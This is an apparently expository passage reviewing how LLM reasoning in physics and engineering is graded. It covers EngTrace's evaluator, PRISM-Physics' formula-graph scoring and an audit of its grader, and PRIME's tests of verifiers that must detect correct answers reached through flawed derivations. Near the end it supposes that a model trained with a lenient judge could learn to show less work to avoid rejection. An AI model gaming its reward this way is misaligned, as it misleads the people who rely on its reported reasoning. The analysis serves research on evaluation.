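Gull and colleagues compared the evaluator with human experts on 300 responses from five models outside the main evaluation, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The problems came from 15 templates, and the selection favoured awkward answers. Only three of the 15 ask for a single number, compared with 89 of the full set of 150 templates. Fifteen experts, three per branch, labelled every step, milestone and final answer in their branch.

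The answer check agreed with the experts' verdict (correct, partial or incorrect) on 93.0% of the responses. Excluding the 19 responses that the experts marked as partial, agreement was 98.6%. For milestones, the team used F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of milestones credited by the evaluator that the experts also credited) and recall (the share of the experts' milestones that the evaluator found). Matching alone had an F1 of 0.926, and adding the judge raised it to 0.958.

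Those two scores come from separate measurements, so the difference between them is not exactly the judge's contribution. The team measured the judge on an earlier set of recorded matches, where adding it raised the score by 0.037 from 0.921.

All three headline figures, 0.930, 0.926 and 0.958, are in-sample. The team chose most of the evaluator's settings by comparing alternatives on the same 300 responses, so the figures probably overstate its performance somewhat. The team tested only the 0.2% answer tolerance on held-out data, fitting it on each half of the responses and measuring agreement on the other half, which was 0.915 and 0.939.

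The experts also read sampled responses from the eleven models in the main evaluation, which were not used in the design. Two experts read each sampled answer verdict and judge ruling, and the table counts each expert's reading separately. For arithmetic flags, the table counts only those that an expert reached a decision on.

| Evaluator's output | Readings or flags | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 166 | 160 |
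| Final answer incorrect | 86 | 75 |
| Milestone reached, according to the judge | 98 | 83 |
| Arithmetic flag | 189 | 171 |

These results support the evaluator's clear verdicts on final answers, but its partial verdicts are much less reliable. When experts rated answers the evaluator had marked partial, they called the answer fully correct in 18 of 36 ratings and incorrect in nine. In the aliasing problem with the gold answer cos(15πn/8), one response gave the equivalent cos(πn/8). The check compared the numbers in the two expressions and marked the answer partial, while both experts called it correct.

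The check can also be too generous. For a queueing problem with a target of 3.45 minutes, it accepted 3.44, but both experts disagreed. The unrounded value was 3.4475, so 3.44 was rounded incorrectly, though it was only 0.01 minutes from the target.

### Flawed steps behind correct answers

The evaluator is much weaker at finding mistakes that don't affect the answer. Among the 300 responses, those with correct answers contained 178 incorrect steps. The arithmetic and judged step checks together found 36% of them, and about 30% of their flags in correct answers were false. The arithmetic check alone has a higher recall, 42.7%, because that figure comes from a later run, while the combined figure uses flags recorded when the team first scored the study.

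Learned verifiers were less precise than the arithmetic check. In correct answers, only about a quarter of the flags raised by the best of three process reward models were right, compared with 82% for the arithmetic check. The judged step check raised only 15 flags on its own in correct answers, and seven were right.

Of the 178 incorrect steps, 175 were calculation slips. That left almost no conceptual errors on which to test the checks, so Gull and colleagues planted the 60 misstated rules mentioned earlier, one in each of 60 clean responses, without changing a digit. In a problem about flow in an open channel, for example, the original step computed the hydraulic radius, the flow's cross-sectional area A divided by the wetted perimeter P:

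R = A / P = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m.

The altered step reads

R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m.

The formula is written upside down, but the values are still calculated with the correct one. The milestones all match, and the arithmetic and final answer are correct, so the deterministic checks flagged none of the altered steps.

Four LLM judges read each altered step and, separately, its original. A judge was credited with detecting the alteration only if it labelled the altered step, but not the original, as a conceptual or calculation error.

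| Judge | Misstated rules caught |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 |

MiMo-V2.5-Pro has a smaller total because some of its calls returned no reply. None of the judges flagged an original step, so their mistakes were missed errors, not false alarms. They did better on 60 other responses in which the team had changed one digit of an intermediate value, catching 43 to 52 of the changes. The errors they missed most often were the kind that code can't detect either.

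In some cases, stating P/A and then doing the right division can fairly be called a typing error rather than a flaw in reasoning, and the test doesn't estimate how often models misstate rules on their own. But it shows that a high EngTrace score is weak evidence that the written explanation is correct, which matters if a student or another engineer is going to rely on it. Trying new numbers helps catch the plain average but not this error, because a solution that states P/A but computes A/P will get every instance right.

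### Other routes and coincidental values

Milestone coverage penalizes valid alternative routes, just as the simple reference check did when a runoff response added two separate flows. One question gives a flow's velocity components, u = −xy and v = x² − 2y², and asks for the vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at x = 1.3 and y = 1.1. The vorticity is the x-derivative of v minus the y-derivative of u. The gold trace evaluates the two derivatives as 2.6 and −1.3, then subtracts them to get 3.9. One response simplified the expression to 2x + x = 3x before substituting, and got 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. It reached only one of the three milestones.

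The judge correctly classified both missing values as not needed, but the response still gets no credit for them. In 33 of 96 readings of milestones that the judge had called missing, the experts also found that the response's method did not need the value. A valid shortcut therefore lowers a response's coverage but not its final-answer score.

Counting unnecessary milestones can change how models compare. With matching alone, Claude Sonnet 5 had a coverage of 0.903 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 0.861, a statistically significant difference. When Gull and colleagues left out the milestones that the judge considered unnecessary, the scores were 0.984 and 0.982. Almost all of the gap therefore came from how closely the two models followed the gold route, rather than from the values that their own routes required. Small differences in coverage between strong models are poor evidence that one reasons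 better.

The program can also give undeserved credit, because it searches only for the value and ignores the quantity's name, its unit and the step in which it appears. A runoff solution that mentions a 15-minute storm would get credit for the total area of 15.0 hectares even if it never added the areas. Allowing for unit factors makes false matches more likely, since 0.633 also matches 63.3 and 38.

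To measure how often this happens, the team matched each model's wrong answers against the milestones of a different instance of the same template. Depending on the model, the wrong answers matched 10% to 18% of those milestones by chance, compared with 38% to 85% of the milestones for their own instance. Coincidence therefore explains a minority of the credit, but not a negligible share for the models at the lower end. The matching also ignores which values depend on which, so a response can get credit for a late result without the steps that lead to it, whereas PRISM-Physics includes those dependencies in its scoring.

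## PRISM-Physics: scoring a derivation as a graph of formulas

*PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) stores each reference solution as a graph that records which formulas lead to which, so its scoring includes the dependencies that milestone coverage ignores. A response that states a formula also gets credit for the formulas needed to derive it. The scorer compares whole equations as well as numbers, so it can grade a derivation that stays in symbols until the end.

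### The solution graph

Each node of the graph is a formula. An arrow from one formula to another means that the solution derives the second from the first. The arrows never form a loop, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Every formula must lead to a final answer, directly or through other formulas, which keeps side remarks out of the graph.

The problems come from a published collection of physics PhD qualifying exams from American universities. A language model rewrote each problem and its solution in three stages. It first put the formulas into standard notation, then defined any unexplained symbols and specified the form of the answer. Finally, it picked out the core formulas and listed the direct prerequisites of each. A language model also reviewed every stage and sent failures back for another attempt, and a program checked that each graph followed the rules. The process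 included no step like the expert certification of EngTrace's templates.

The runoff problem gives a graph of three formulas:

1. Total area: A = A₁ + A₂
2. Weighted coefficient: C = (C₁ × A₁ + C₂ × A₂) / A
3. Peak flow: Q = C × i × A / 360

The coefficient needs the total area, and the flow needs both. The scoring rule is

score = (matched formulas + all their other prerequisites) / all formulas.

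A matched formula also earns credit for the prerequisites of its prerequisites. A response that matches only the weighted coefficient also gets credit for the area and scores 2/3. A response that matches only the flow formula gets credit for all three formulas and scores 1.

Zhao and colleagues contrast this rule with two simpler ones. Strict matching credits only the formulas a response states, so both responses would get 1/3, and a solver who merges two steps into one would lose marks. Prefix credit also counts every formula that comes before a matched one in the written solution. For the three formulas above, it gives the same scores as the graph because each formula depends on all the earlier ones.

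Prefix scoring and graph scoring give different results when a solution has independent branches. Suppose the reference solution computes the flows from two pieces of land, Q₁ and Q₂, and then adds them. Under prefix scoring, a response that states only Q₂ would also get credit for Q₁, because Q₁ comes earlier in the reference solution. Under graph scoring, it would get no credit for Q₁, because Q₂ doesn't depend on Q₁.

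| Reference solution | Only formula matched | Strict matching | Prefix credit | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted coefficient | C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Weighted coefficient | Q | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate flows | Q₂ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The difference can be much larger in a long solution. One problem that Zhao and colleagues print in full gives an electric field and asks for the charge density that produces it, then for the total charge. Its graph has 24 formulas. The eleventh is a standard mathematical identity with no prerequisites, so a response that matches only that formula would score 11/24 with prefix credit but 1/24 with the graph.

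### Whether a correct answer earns its prerequisites

Zhao and colleagues prove that their graph and scoring rule are optimal under two assumptions. The first is that whenever matched formulas justify credit for another formula, one of them is enough on its own. The second is that a prerequisite always comes earlier in the reference solution than the formula that needs it.

Under these assumptions, one theorem shows that every set of credit rules corresponds to exactly one graph, so the graph neither loses a rule nor adds one. A second theorem shows that the rule above is the only scoring policy that credits every matched formula, credits the prerequisites of every formula it credits, and credits nothing else. The proofs are a few lines each because the conditions nearly restate the rule. "Optimal" therefore means that no other rule meets these conditions. The theorems assume that a response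 that reaches a formula deserves credit for its prerequisites.

That link does not hold for a lucky guess. The earlier runoff response used a plain average and got the wrong coefficient, but still wrote 1.90. The graph would give it full marks, compared with two points out of three on the simple reference check.

Zhao and colleagues chose this behaviour. Their instructions for building the graphs require a correct final answer to earn full marks. This helps responses that take a valid alternative route, such as adding two separate flows, which would otherwise earn one point out of three. But a lucky guess also earns full marks, because the rule checks only which formulas match.

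This also loses an advantage of comparing equations instead of values. An equation check can catch one of the misstated rules that Gull and colleagues planted, R = P/A instead of R = A/P, because the two are not equivalent. But under graph scoring, the correct final answer restores the credit for the missing formula, so the score stays at 1.

The electric-field problem is an extreme case. Its last formula is Q = 0, for the total charge, and the other 23 formulas all lead to it. A response that stated only "Q = 0", which is easy to guess, would score 24 out of 24 even though it never gave the charge density that the first part asks for.

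A response scores 1 if all its final answers are right, regardless of its steps, so the step score can only distinguish between responses that miss at least one answer.

*DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026), which covers mathematics problems, instead builds the graph from the response's own steps. It counts a solution as perfect reasoning only if the answer is correct and every step before the answer is used in a later step. In one example, a response reaches the right answer but includes the false claim that an equation always has two solutions. No later step uses that claim, so the solution doesn't count as perfect reasoning.

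This condition catches irrelevant steps but doesn't test whether the relevant ones are right. In the lucky runoff guess, the final line uses both the area and the false coefficient, so the response would still count as perfect reasoning. A correct solution with an extra check of its result wouldn't count as perfect unless a later step used the check.

### Testing whether two equations are equivalent

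Graph scoring only works if the program recognizes a formula in whatever form the response gives it. The program first puts the reference equation and the response's equation into common terms by replacing physical constants with standard expressions or numbers, inserting values given in the problem, and converting units. For example, Coulomb's constant k becomes 1/(4πε₀), and 50 Hz becomes 50 s⁻¹.

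It then compares the equations by trial:

1. Choose one variable at random as the unknown.
2. Give every other variable a random value between 2 and 20.
3. Solve both equations for the unknown.
4. Compare the two sets of solutions, allowing a relative difference of one part in a million.

The program runs up to 40 trials. It accepts the pair if at least ten trials produce solutions and the solutions agree every time.

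Suppose the reference formula is Q = C × i × A / 360, the response has rearranged it as C = 360 × Q / (i × A), and all four letters are treated as variables. The first trial solves for C with random values Q = 5, i = 10 and A = 6. The reference becomes 5 = C × 10 × 6 / 360, so C = 30. The response gives 360 × 5 / (10 × 6), which is also 30. No real surface has a runoff coefficient of 30, but the trial only tests whether the algebra matches. In a second trial, with A unknown and Q = 4, C = 3 and i = 12, both equations give A = 40. If the response had misplaced the area and written C = 360 × Q × A / i, it would have given 1,080 in the first trial and been rejected.

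This test is more flexible than comparing the structure of two expressions, as PHYBench, another physics benchmark, does. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that PHYBench's grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal for every P, so testing them with random values would show no difference.

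Random trials can occasionally pass a wrong formula. Zhao and colleagues consider two formulas for a position x that differ by a factor of two in one term, where that term is only about 10⁻⁸ of the total. Solving for x doesn't reveal the difference because it is smaller than the tolerance, but solving for the size of the small term does. About half of the possible unknowns reveal the difference, so the chance that ten trials all miss it is about one in a thousand.

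Rejecting a correct formula is probably the more common mistake. Some formulas are equal only under conditions that the problem implies. For example, Kepler's third law can contain √(a³) or a√a, which are equal only if the orbit's size, a, is positive. Zhao and colleagues therefore draw only positive values, but the program still misses other equivalences that depend on context, such as an integral written with a different variable. It also misreads some notation for integrals and vectors. If fewer than ten of the 40 trials produce a solution, it rejects the pair even if the two equations are identical.

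Rounding can also cause mismatches. With a tolerance of one part in a million, 1.899 doesn't match 1.90. The rewritten problems specify how many significant figures an approximate final answer needs, but a solver may still round intermediate values differently from the reference.

### Agreement with experts

Zhao and colleagues tested the whole method by comparing its scores with expert grades for 70 solutions written by DeepSeek-V3, ten from each of seven areas of physics. Two experts graded each solution, and a third settled large disagreements. The researchers measured agreement using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two graders rank all the solutions in the same order, 0 if their rankings are unrelated and −1 if one ranking reverses the other.

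| Method | Kendall's tau with experts |
|---|---|
| Graph scoring | 0.346 |
| LLM judge | 0.294 |
| Earlier step scorer, from the PhysReason benchmark | 0.213 |

All three figures are modest. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.346 means that graph scoring and the experts put about 67% of pairs of solutions in the same order, compared with 50% for a random ranking. Graph scoring's lead of 0.05 over the LLM judge could easily be chance, since the reported p-value for graph scoring implies a standard error of about 0.09. The judge also gave each solution only a 0 or a 1, so the results don't show how graph scoring would compare with a judge that grades the steps.

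### Scores from 2025 and a later audit

Zhao and colleagues tested 17 models in 2025. The table gives the text-only results, in per cent, for five of them.

| Model | Final answers, all problems | Steps, all problems | Final answers, hard problems | Steps, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 29.36 | 54.13 | 21.99 | 50.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.99 | 41.19 | 18.67 | 34.61 |
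| Grok 4 | 23.34 | 47.29 | 14.87 | 41.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.14 | 27.11 | 3.07 | 19.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8.72 | 16.27 | 2.30 | 6.79 |

A fully correct response scores 100% on steps, so the gap between the two scores comes entirely from partial credit on the other responses. For GPT-5, those responses must have averaged about 35% on steps overall, with 33% on easy problems and 36% on hard ones. GPT-5 missed the answer more often on hard problems, but when it did, it still got credit for about a third of the formulas.

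On hard problems, final-answer accuracy averages 9.9% across the 21 text-only runs, but it is at least 10% in ten of them, including GPT-5's at high effort. Zhao and colleagues say in their discussion that accuracy on hard problems falls below 10%, which is true only as an average.

A later audit casts doubt on all of these absolute figures. Ansari and colleagues, a team led from Yale, ran GPT-5.6-Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, on 100 of the benchmark's 833 text-only questions. The grader rejected every attempt on 74 of them. Physicists reviewed these 74 cases and attributed none to the model. The grader had rejected a correct answer in 48 cases, and the question or the reference answer was defective in the other 26.

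Ansari and colleagues dropped the 26 defective questions, which by coincidence also left 74. They used an LLM judge to compare final answers. The table gives accuracy averaged over four attempts per question.

| Model | Original grading, 100 questions | Corrected grading, 74 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 13.00% | 94.59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.25% | 87.84% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7.50% | 84.80% |

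Most of the rise must come from the change in grading rather than from dropping questions. GPT-5.6-Sol's original score is equivalent to 13 solved questions, and even if all 13 were among the 74 that remained, its accuracy would have been only 18%.

The audit didn't include the 2025 models, so it gives no corrected scores for them. But under the original grading, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 13%, less than half of GPT-5's score on the full benchmark a year earlier. Although the questions and prompts were not identical, a faulty grader is a much more likely explanation than a decline in ability. The 2025 results therefore probably understate what those models could do, perhaps by a large margin.

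Ansari and colleagues checked only final answers. The step scores probably contain similar errors because they rely on the same kind of equation matching, though the audit didn't estimate how many. A missed match can have a particularly large effect on a graph-based score, because if the program fails to recognize a correct final formula, the response also loses credit for every prerequisite that it didn't write out in a recognizable form.

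The electric-field problem shows how a reference solution can be defective. The question gives a field of strength A e^(−br)/r. To find the charge density, the reference first works out the field's divergence, a measure of how much field spreads out from each point, and correctly gets

A e^(−br)/r² − A b e^(−br)/r.

Two formulas later it has a different divergence,

−A b e^(−br)/r² + 4πA δ(r),

where δ(r) represents a charge concentrated at the origin. This second result belongs to a field of A e^(−br)/r². The units that the question states for A, volt-metres, also fit r² and not r, so the problem probably lost an exponent when someone scanned or rewrote it. A model that solves the question as printed will get a charge density that doesn't match the reference. It can still earn full marks for its steps by going on to find the total charge, because that is zero for both fields.

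### The first wrong step

Zhao and colleagues also used a language model to classify the first wrong step in solutions from six models as one of seven types of error.

| Type of error | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Condition or assumption | Giving n = 3 as the largest exponent for a stable orbit when the condition is n < 3 |
| Derivation or computation | Reversing the signs of two terms while differentiating |
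| Modelling or process understanding | Denying that special starting conditions can make a heavily damped system settle faster |
| Use of a physical law | Adding a momentum term for water that leaks from a bucket with no speed relative to it |
| Relationship between variables | Using a satellite's distance from the Earth's centre in place of its height |
| Units | Combining a decay rate per year with a counting time in hours |
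| Diagram | Treating light that travels downwards as if it travelled upwards |

The first three types were the most common. Two of them concern how the solver sets up the physics, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal them. In the damping example, the response gave the correct damping value, but its mistake was in a sentence of prose, which a formula matcher can't check.

The matcher's errors also affect the classification. The language model received the list of matched equations and was told that the scoring already showed which parts were wrong and that its task was to explain why. If the matcher had rejected a correct formula, the model would have had to find a cause for an error that didn't exist. Since the audit found so many correct answers among the rejected ones, the ranking of error types is tentative at best.

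The orbit example also shows that a label can attribute a fault in the question to the model. The task was to find the maximum value of n at which the orbit is stable. The model derived the correct condition, n < 3, and then answered 3. That answer is strictly wrong because the orbit isn't stable at exactly 3, but n < 3 has no maximum, and the required format, "ans = …", left no good way to write that. The reference answer, "ans = n < 3", is not a maximum either.

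## PRIME: correct answers reached through flawed derivations

PRISM-Physics gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether verifiers can tell the two apart. Each item contains a question and a finished response, and the verifier has to decide whether to accept the response.

### A circle of radius 2

In the team's example, the question asks for the area of a circle with a radius of 2. The response uses 2πr, the formula for the circumference, and gets 2π × 2 = 4π. The correct formula, πr², also gives 4π, but the two results match only at this radius. For a radius of 3, the circumference formula would give 6π instead of the correct 9π.

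This response uses the wrong rule for an area, but it passes a local check because 2π × 2 is 4π. It also passes a reference check because it contains the only reference value. A textbook problem comes with one set of numbers, so a person or a model has to read the derivation to notice the error.

Wang and colleagues show how three kinds of verifier handle the response, which writes its answer as "4pi". A rule-based verifier correctly rejects it, but only because it can't match "4pi" with "4π". A verifier that compares only the meaning of the answers wrongly accepts it. An LLM judge instructed to examine the derivation correctly rejects it because the formula is wrong.

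### Choosing responses that are hard to judge

The team, most of whom work at the Chinese AI company StepFun, started with over seven million problems from university textbooks and final exams. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to remove questions without a single, checkable answer. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then attempted the rest, and the team kept a problem only if at least one of them reached the textbook's answer. This removed many problems with misprinted answers, but also every problem that none of the three models solved.

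Several models each wrote one response to every remaining problem. GPT-OSS-120B judged each response eight times, and the team kept only the responses on which it disagreed with itself. If it accepts a response with probability p each time, and the eight verdicts are independent, the response survives with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

A response that the judge accepts half the time is almost certain to survive. One that it accepts 90% of the time has a 57% chance of surviving, and one that it accepts 99% of the time has an 8% chance.

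Eighteen domain experts then gave each surviving response two labels. The outcome label records whether the final answer is correct. The overall label is positive only if the answer is correct and the derivation is sound. The finished benchmark has 2,530 responses from 16 fields.

PRIME therefore consists of borderline cases, and a verifier that gets 80% of them right would probably do better on ordinary responses. But the filter also discards as easy any flawed derivation that GPT-OSS-120B accepted all eight times, and those are the most dangerous ones for anyone who trains a model with that judge. Accuracy on PRIME can't be converted into an error rate on ordinary responses. It is also slightly unfair to GPT-OSS-120B, since all the items were difficult for that model.

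### How common lucky guesses are

Wang and colleagues introduce the problem with an expert review of responses from a range of models to 2,500 science and mathematics questions. The experts classified 16.98% of the responses as lucky guesses.

The verifiers' scores suggest that this figure describes the filtered benchmark, not ordinary responses. CompassVerifier-32B, which judges only the final answer, agrees with the outcome labels on 88.68% of PRIME and with the overall labels on 73.29%. The two labels differ only for lucky guesses, of which it accepts 95.34% and rejects 4.66%. If lucky guesses make up a share s of the benchmark, then

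s × (0.9534 − 0.0466) = 0.8868 − 0.7329,

which gives s = 17.0%. The same calculation for three other answer-checking verifiers also gives 17.0%. The agreement with the team's 16.98% is too close to be a coincidence, so the rate among ordinary responses is still unknown.

Better evidence on how often correct answers come from flawed derivations comes from mathematics. For *ProcessBench*, the test set used for the F1 scores for process reward models given earlier, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the first wrong step in solutions by open Qwen and Llama models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did the same for solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems.

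| Problems | Correct answers examined | Share with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH, school competitions | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad level | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH, olympiad level | 500 | 51.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 154 | 15.6% |

These percentages are shares of the correct answers, whereas PRIME's 17% is a share of all responses, so the share among PRIME's correct answers must be higher than 17%.

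In mathematics, the flaws become much more common as problems get harder. But the models in *ProcessBench* date from 2024, and the physics figure suggests that newer models do better even on very hard questions. The definitions also differ, since Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error, while Yeadon and colleagues count only false claims. Labels are also hard to settle. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions because no three of up to five experts agreed on the label.

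Many of these flaws are also harmless. Yeadon and colleagues sorted their 24 cases by the role of the error:

- Eight errors were in an exploratory branch, or the model repaired them before the end.
- Seven were in side remarks.
- Seven were slips in numbers or algebra too small to change the requested answer.
- Two were in the argument that supported the answer.

One of the last two concerned a mute on the bridge of a violin. Part of the question asked whether a resonance frequency moves up or down. The model argued that an amplitude decreases and answered "down". The frequency does fall, because the mute adds mass, but the model had reasoned about the wrong quantity. Only two correct answers in 154 were reached by luck in this way, through an argument that didn't support them. Removing bad arguments is therefore a much smaller problem for a trainer than removing every false statement.

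Some apparent lucky guesses may come from memory. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classified flawed solutions from a small model trained on outcome rewards. Some contained a "miracle step", where the correct result appears after steps that don't lead to it. The researchers then had the model answer without any working and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flaw. So the model could often reach the answer without the derivation, possibly because it had seen the problem before. PRIME's problems come from published textbooks, so models may have seen them before too.

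Models far more capable than the small model also reach some correct answers through flawed derivations. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed solutions. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had flawed derivations, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are unrepresentative because of how the questions were selected.

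### High scores from verifiers that miss lucky guesses

The best verifier on PRIME, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, matches the experts' overall labels on 88.56% of responses. Wang and colleagues also report results for eight other verifiers on the lucky guesses alone. The first four in the table are specialized answer checkers, and the others are general models prompted as judges. All figures are percentages.

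| Verifier | Outcome accuracy | Overall accuracy | Lucky guesses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.68 | 73.29 | 4.66 |
| Tencent-Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 84.84 | 70.87 | 8.86 |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 88.17 | 74.28 | 9.09 |
| xVerify-9B-C | 84.92 | 71.98 | 11.89 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.43 | 75.23 | 22.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.77 | 77.32 | 29.37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.04 | 79.74 | 36.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.99 | 81.64 | 45.92 |

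Overall accuracy can be high because five in six responses aren't lucky guesses, and the final answer is usually enough to judge those correctly. A verifier that compared final answers perfectly but never read a derivation would score about 83%, higher than GPT-OSS-120B, without catching any lucky guesses.

The last column accounts for most of the difference between the verifiers. Without the lucky guesses, CompassVerifier is right on about 87% of responses and GPT-OSS-120B on about 89%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is not among the eight, but its overall score implies that it caught at least about a third of the lucky guesses, even if all its mistakes were on them.

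A verifier can also reject lucky guesses without checking the derivations. Math-Verify, the rule-based verifier, has an outcome accuracy of 67.71% and an overall accuracy of 65.93%. By the same calculation as before, it must reject about 45% of the lucky guesses, almost as many as GPT-OSS-120B. It doesn't check derivations, but it rejects so many correct answers for their format that some lucky guesses, like the "4pi" in the circle problem, are bound to be among them.

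Judges that reason at length before giving a verdict do better. The July 2025 reasoning version of Qwen3-4B has an overall accuracy of 81.36%, compared with 73.13% for the version that answers directly. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar difference in mathematics, where o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored an F1 of 87.9 at finding the first error and GPT-4o scored 61.9.

The judges' instructions may also explain some of the leniency. Wang and colleagues tell them to presume that a solution is correct unless they find a fundamental error. A response with no derivation counts as having a correct one by default.

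### When an LLM judge can be trusted

A judge may miss a flaw because it couldn't have solved the problem itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions on business, finance, mathematics and reasoning. The researchers compared experts' grades for 1,200 responses with those of five LLM judges, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

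GPT-4o, grading one response at a time, had a kappa of 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't. With a correct reference solution written by a person, these rose to 0.59 and 0.81. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, a deliberately wrong reference lowered the five judges' average kappa from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21.

This seems to favour PRIME's set-up, in which the judge always receives a reference, although PRIME usually supplies only the final result, whereas Krumdick and colleagues supplied worked solutions. A judge can use the final result to identify a wrong answer, but not to detect a lucky guess, because the guess matches it.

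Yeadon and colleagues measured this difference directly. Eight LLM judges read the physics solutions, first without the reference answer and then with it. Seeing the reference answer raised the share of flawed solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong. When the final answer was correct, the share fell by 8 points, but with only 24 such solutions the true effect could be zero. Among solutions with correct answers, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions) was 0.586 without the reference and 0.597 with it, compared with 0.5 for random verdicts.

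The researchers then gave seven of the judges false references. When the reference was a flawed solution's own wrong answer, the share of flawed solutions the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no reference. Without a reference, judges had located the first error exactly in 177 cases. With the false reference, they judged the solution sound in 98 of them. In the opposite test, the researchers paired sound solutions with a wrong reference. The share flagged rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags blamed a correct step before the conclusion.

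So judges partly infer the quality of a derivation from its answer. Yeadon and colleagues note that this isn't irrational if the reference is reliable, because most derivations with correct answers are sound. But it leads to the wrong verdict on a lucky guess. The judges in EngTrace's misstated-rule test also missed most of the errors. A judge that also received a full reference derivation might do better, but none of these experiments tests that on lucky guesses.

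### Paying only for sound derivations

An imperfect judge may still be good enough to train with. Wang and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with the reward

R = O × C.

O is 1 if the final answer is correct, and C is 1 if the judge considers the derivation sound and consistent with the answer. Otherwise each is 0. A correct answer therefore gets no reward if the judge rejects its derivation, and neither does a good derivation with an error at the end. The comparison runs used O alone as the reward. Both setups used GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, and training lasted 300 steps.

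The judge gives one verdict on the whole derivation, so the reward doesn't identify which step is wrong. Unlike in training with deterministic step checks, no program recomputes anything.

The table gives final-answer accuracy, in per cent, on seven tests. The three AIME-style tests and MATH-500 cover competition mathematics, GPQA-Diamond covers graduate-level science, and SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro cover many subjects.

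| Test | 8B, answer only | 8B, answer and derivation | 14B, answer only | 14B, answer and derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.04 | 29.64 | 28.85 | 37.14 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.65 | 22.40 | 21.61 | 30.73 |
| Beyond-AIME | 7.94 | 10.94 | 11.27 | 18.58 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.18 | 45.45 | 45.17 | 50.66 |
| SuperGPQA | 26.91 | 31.00 | 41.26 | 31.60 |
| MATH-500 | 83.20 | 86.40 | 85.00 | 91.20 |
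| MMLU-Pro | 64.90 | 66.12 | 68.86 | 69.61 |
| Average | 37.12 | 41.70 | 43.15 | 47.07 |

Before training, the two models averaged 17.13% and 24.79%. Rewarding correct answers accounts for most of the improvement, and also judging the derivation adds another 4.6 points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger. The stricter reward did better in 13 of the 14 comparisons.

The exception is the 14B model's SuperGPQA score, which is almost ten points lower with the stricter reward. A general loss of knowledge probably didn't cause the drop, since the model's MMLU-Pro score rose slightly. SuperGPQA scores also ranged from 28.19% to 40.50% among the 14B models that Wang and colleagues trained with other verifiers, and better verifiers didn't consistently produce higher scores. The drop may therefore reflect something peculiar to individual training runs, such as how a model learned to present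 its answers. But if a run can lose almost ten points on one test for unknown reasons, some of the gains on the other tests may also be partly luck.

A judge that misses more than half of PRIME's lucky guesses still helps, because it only has to reject flawed derivations more often than sound ones. It probably also does better on ordinary responses than on PRIME's borderline cases. However, if the judge had the same instructions in training as in the benchmark, it would pass a bare answer with no derivation, so a model could learn to avoid rejection by showing less work.

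All seven tests grade final answers, so they don't measure whether the models' derivations became sounder. Mang and colleagues measured this in mathematics. They rewarded a small model based on grades from a second model, which checked each whole solution against a list of criteria for that problem. Miracle steps fell by 71%. The share of AIME 2024 problems that the small model solved with both a correct answer and a sound derivation at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

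Lucky guesses may also be useful at the start of training. *FAPO* (2025), which describes a training method that penalizes them, found that they made up 20% to 40% of correct responses across various models. They were most common early in training, when they helped the model reach correct answers at all. Penalizing them slowed progress at first but improved the final results.

### Whether a PRIME score predicts the training gain

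Wang and colleagues repeated the training with other verifiers and compared each verifier's overall accuracy on PRIME with the average score of the model it trained. Across five verifiers, a linear fit explains 93.7% of the variance in the 8B models' scores and 92.0% in the 14B models' scores. They conclude that PRIME is a reliable way to choose a verifier.

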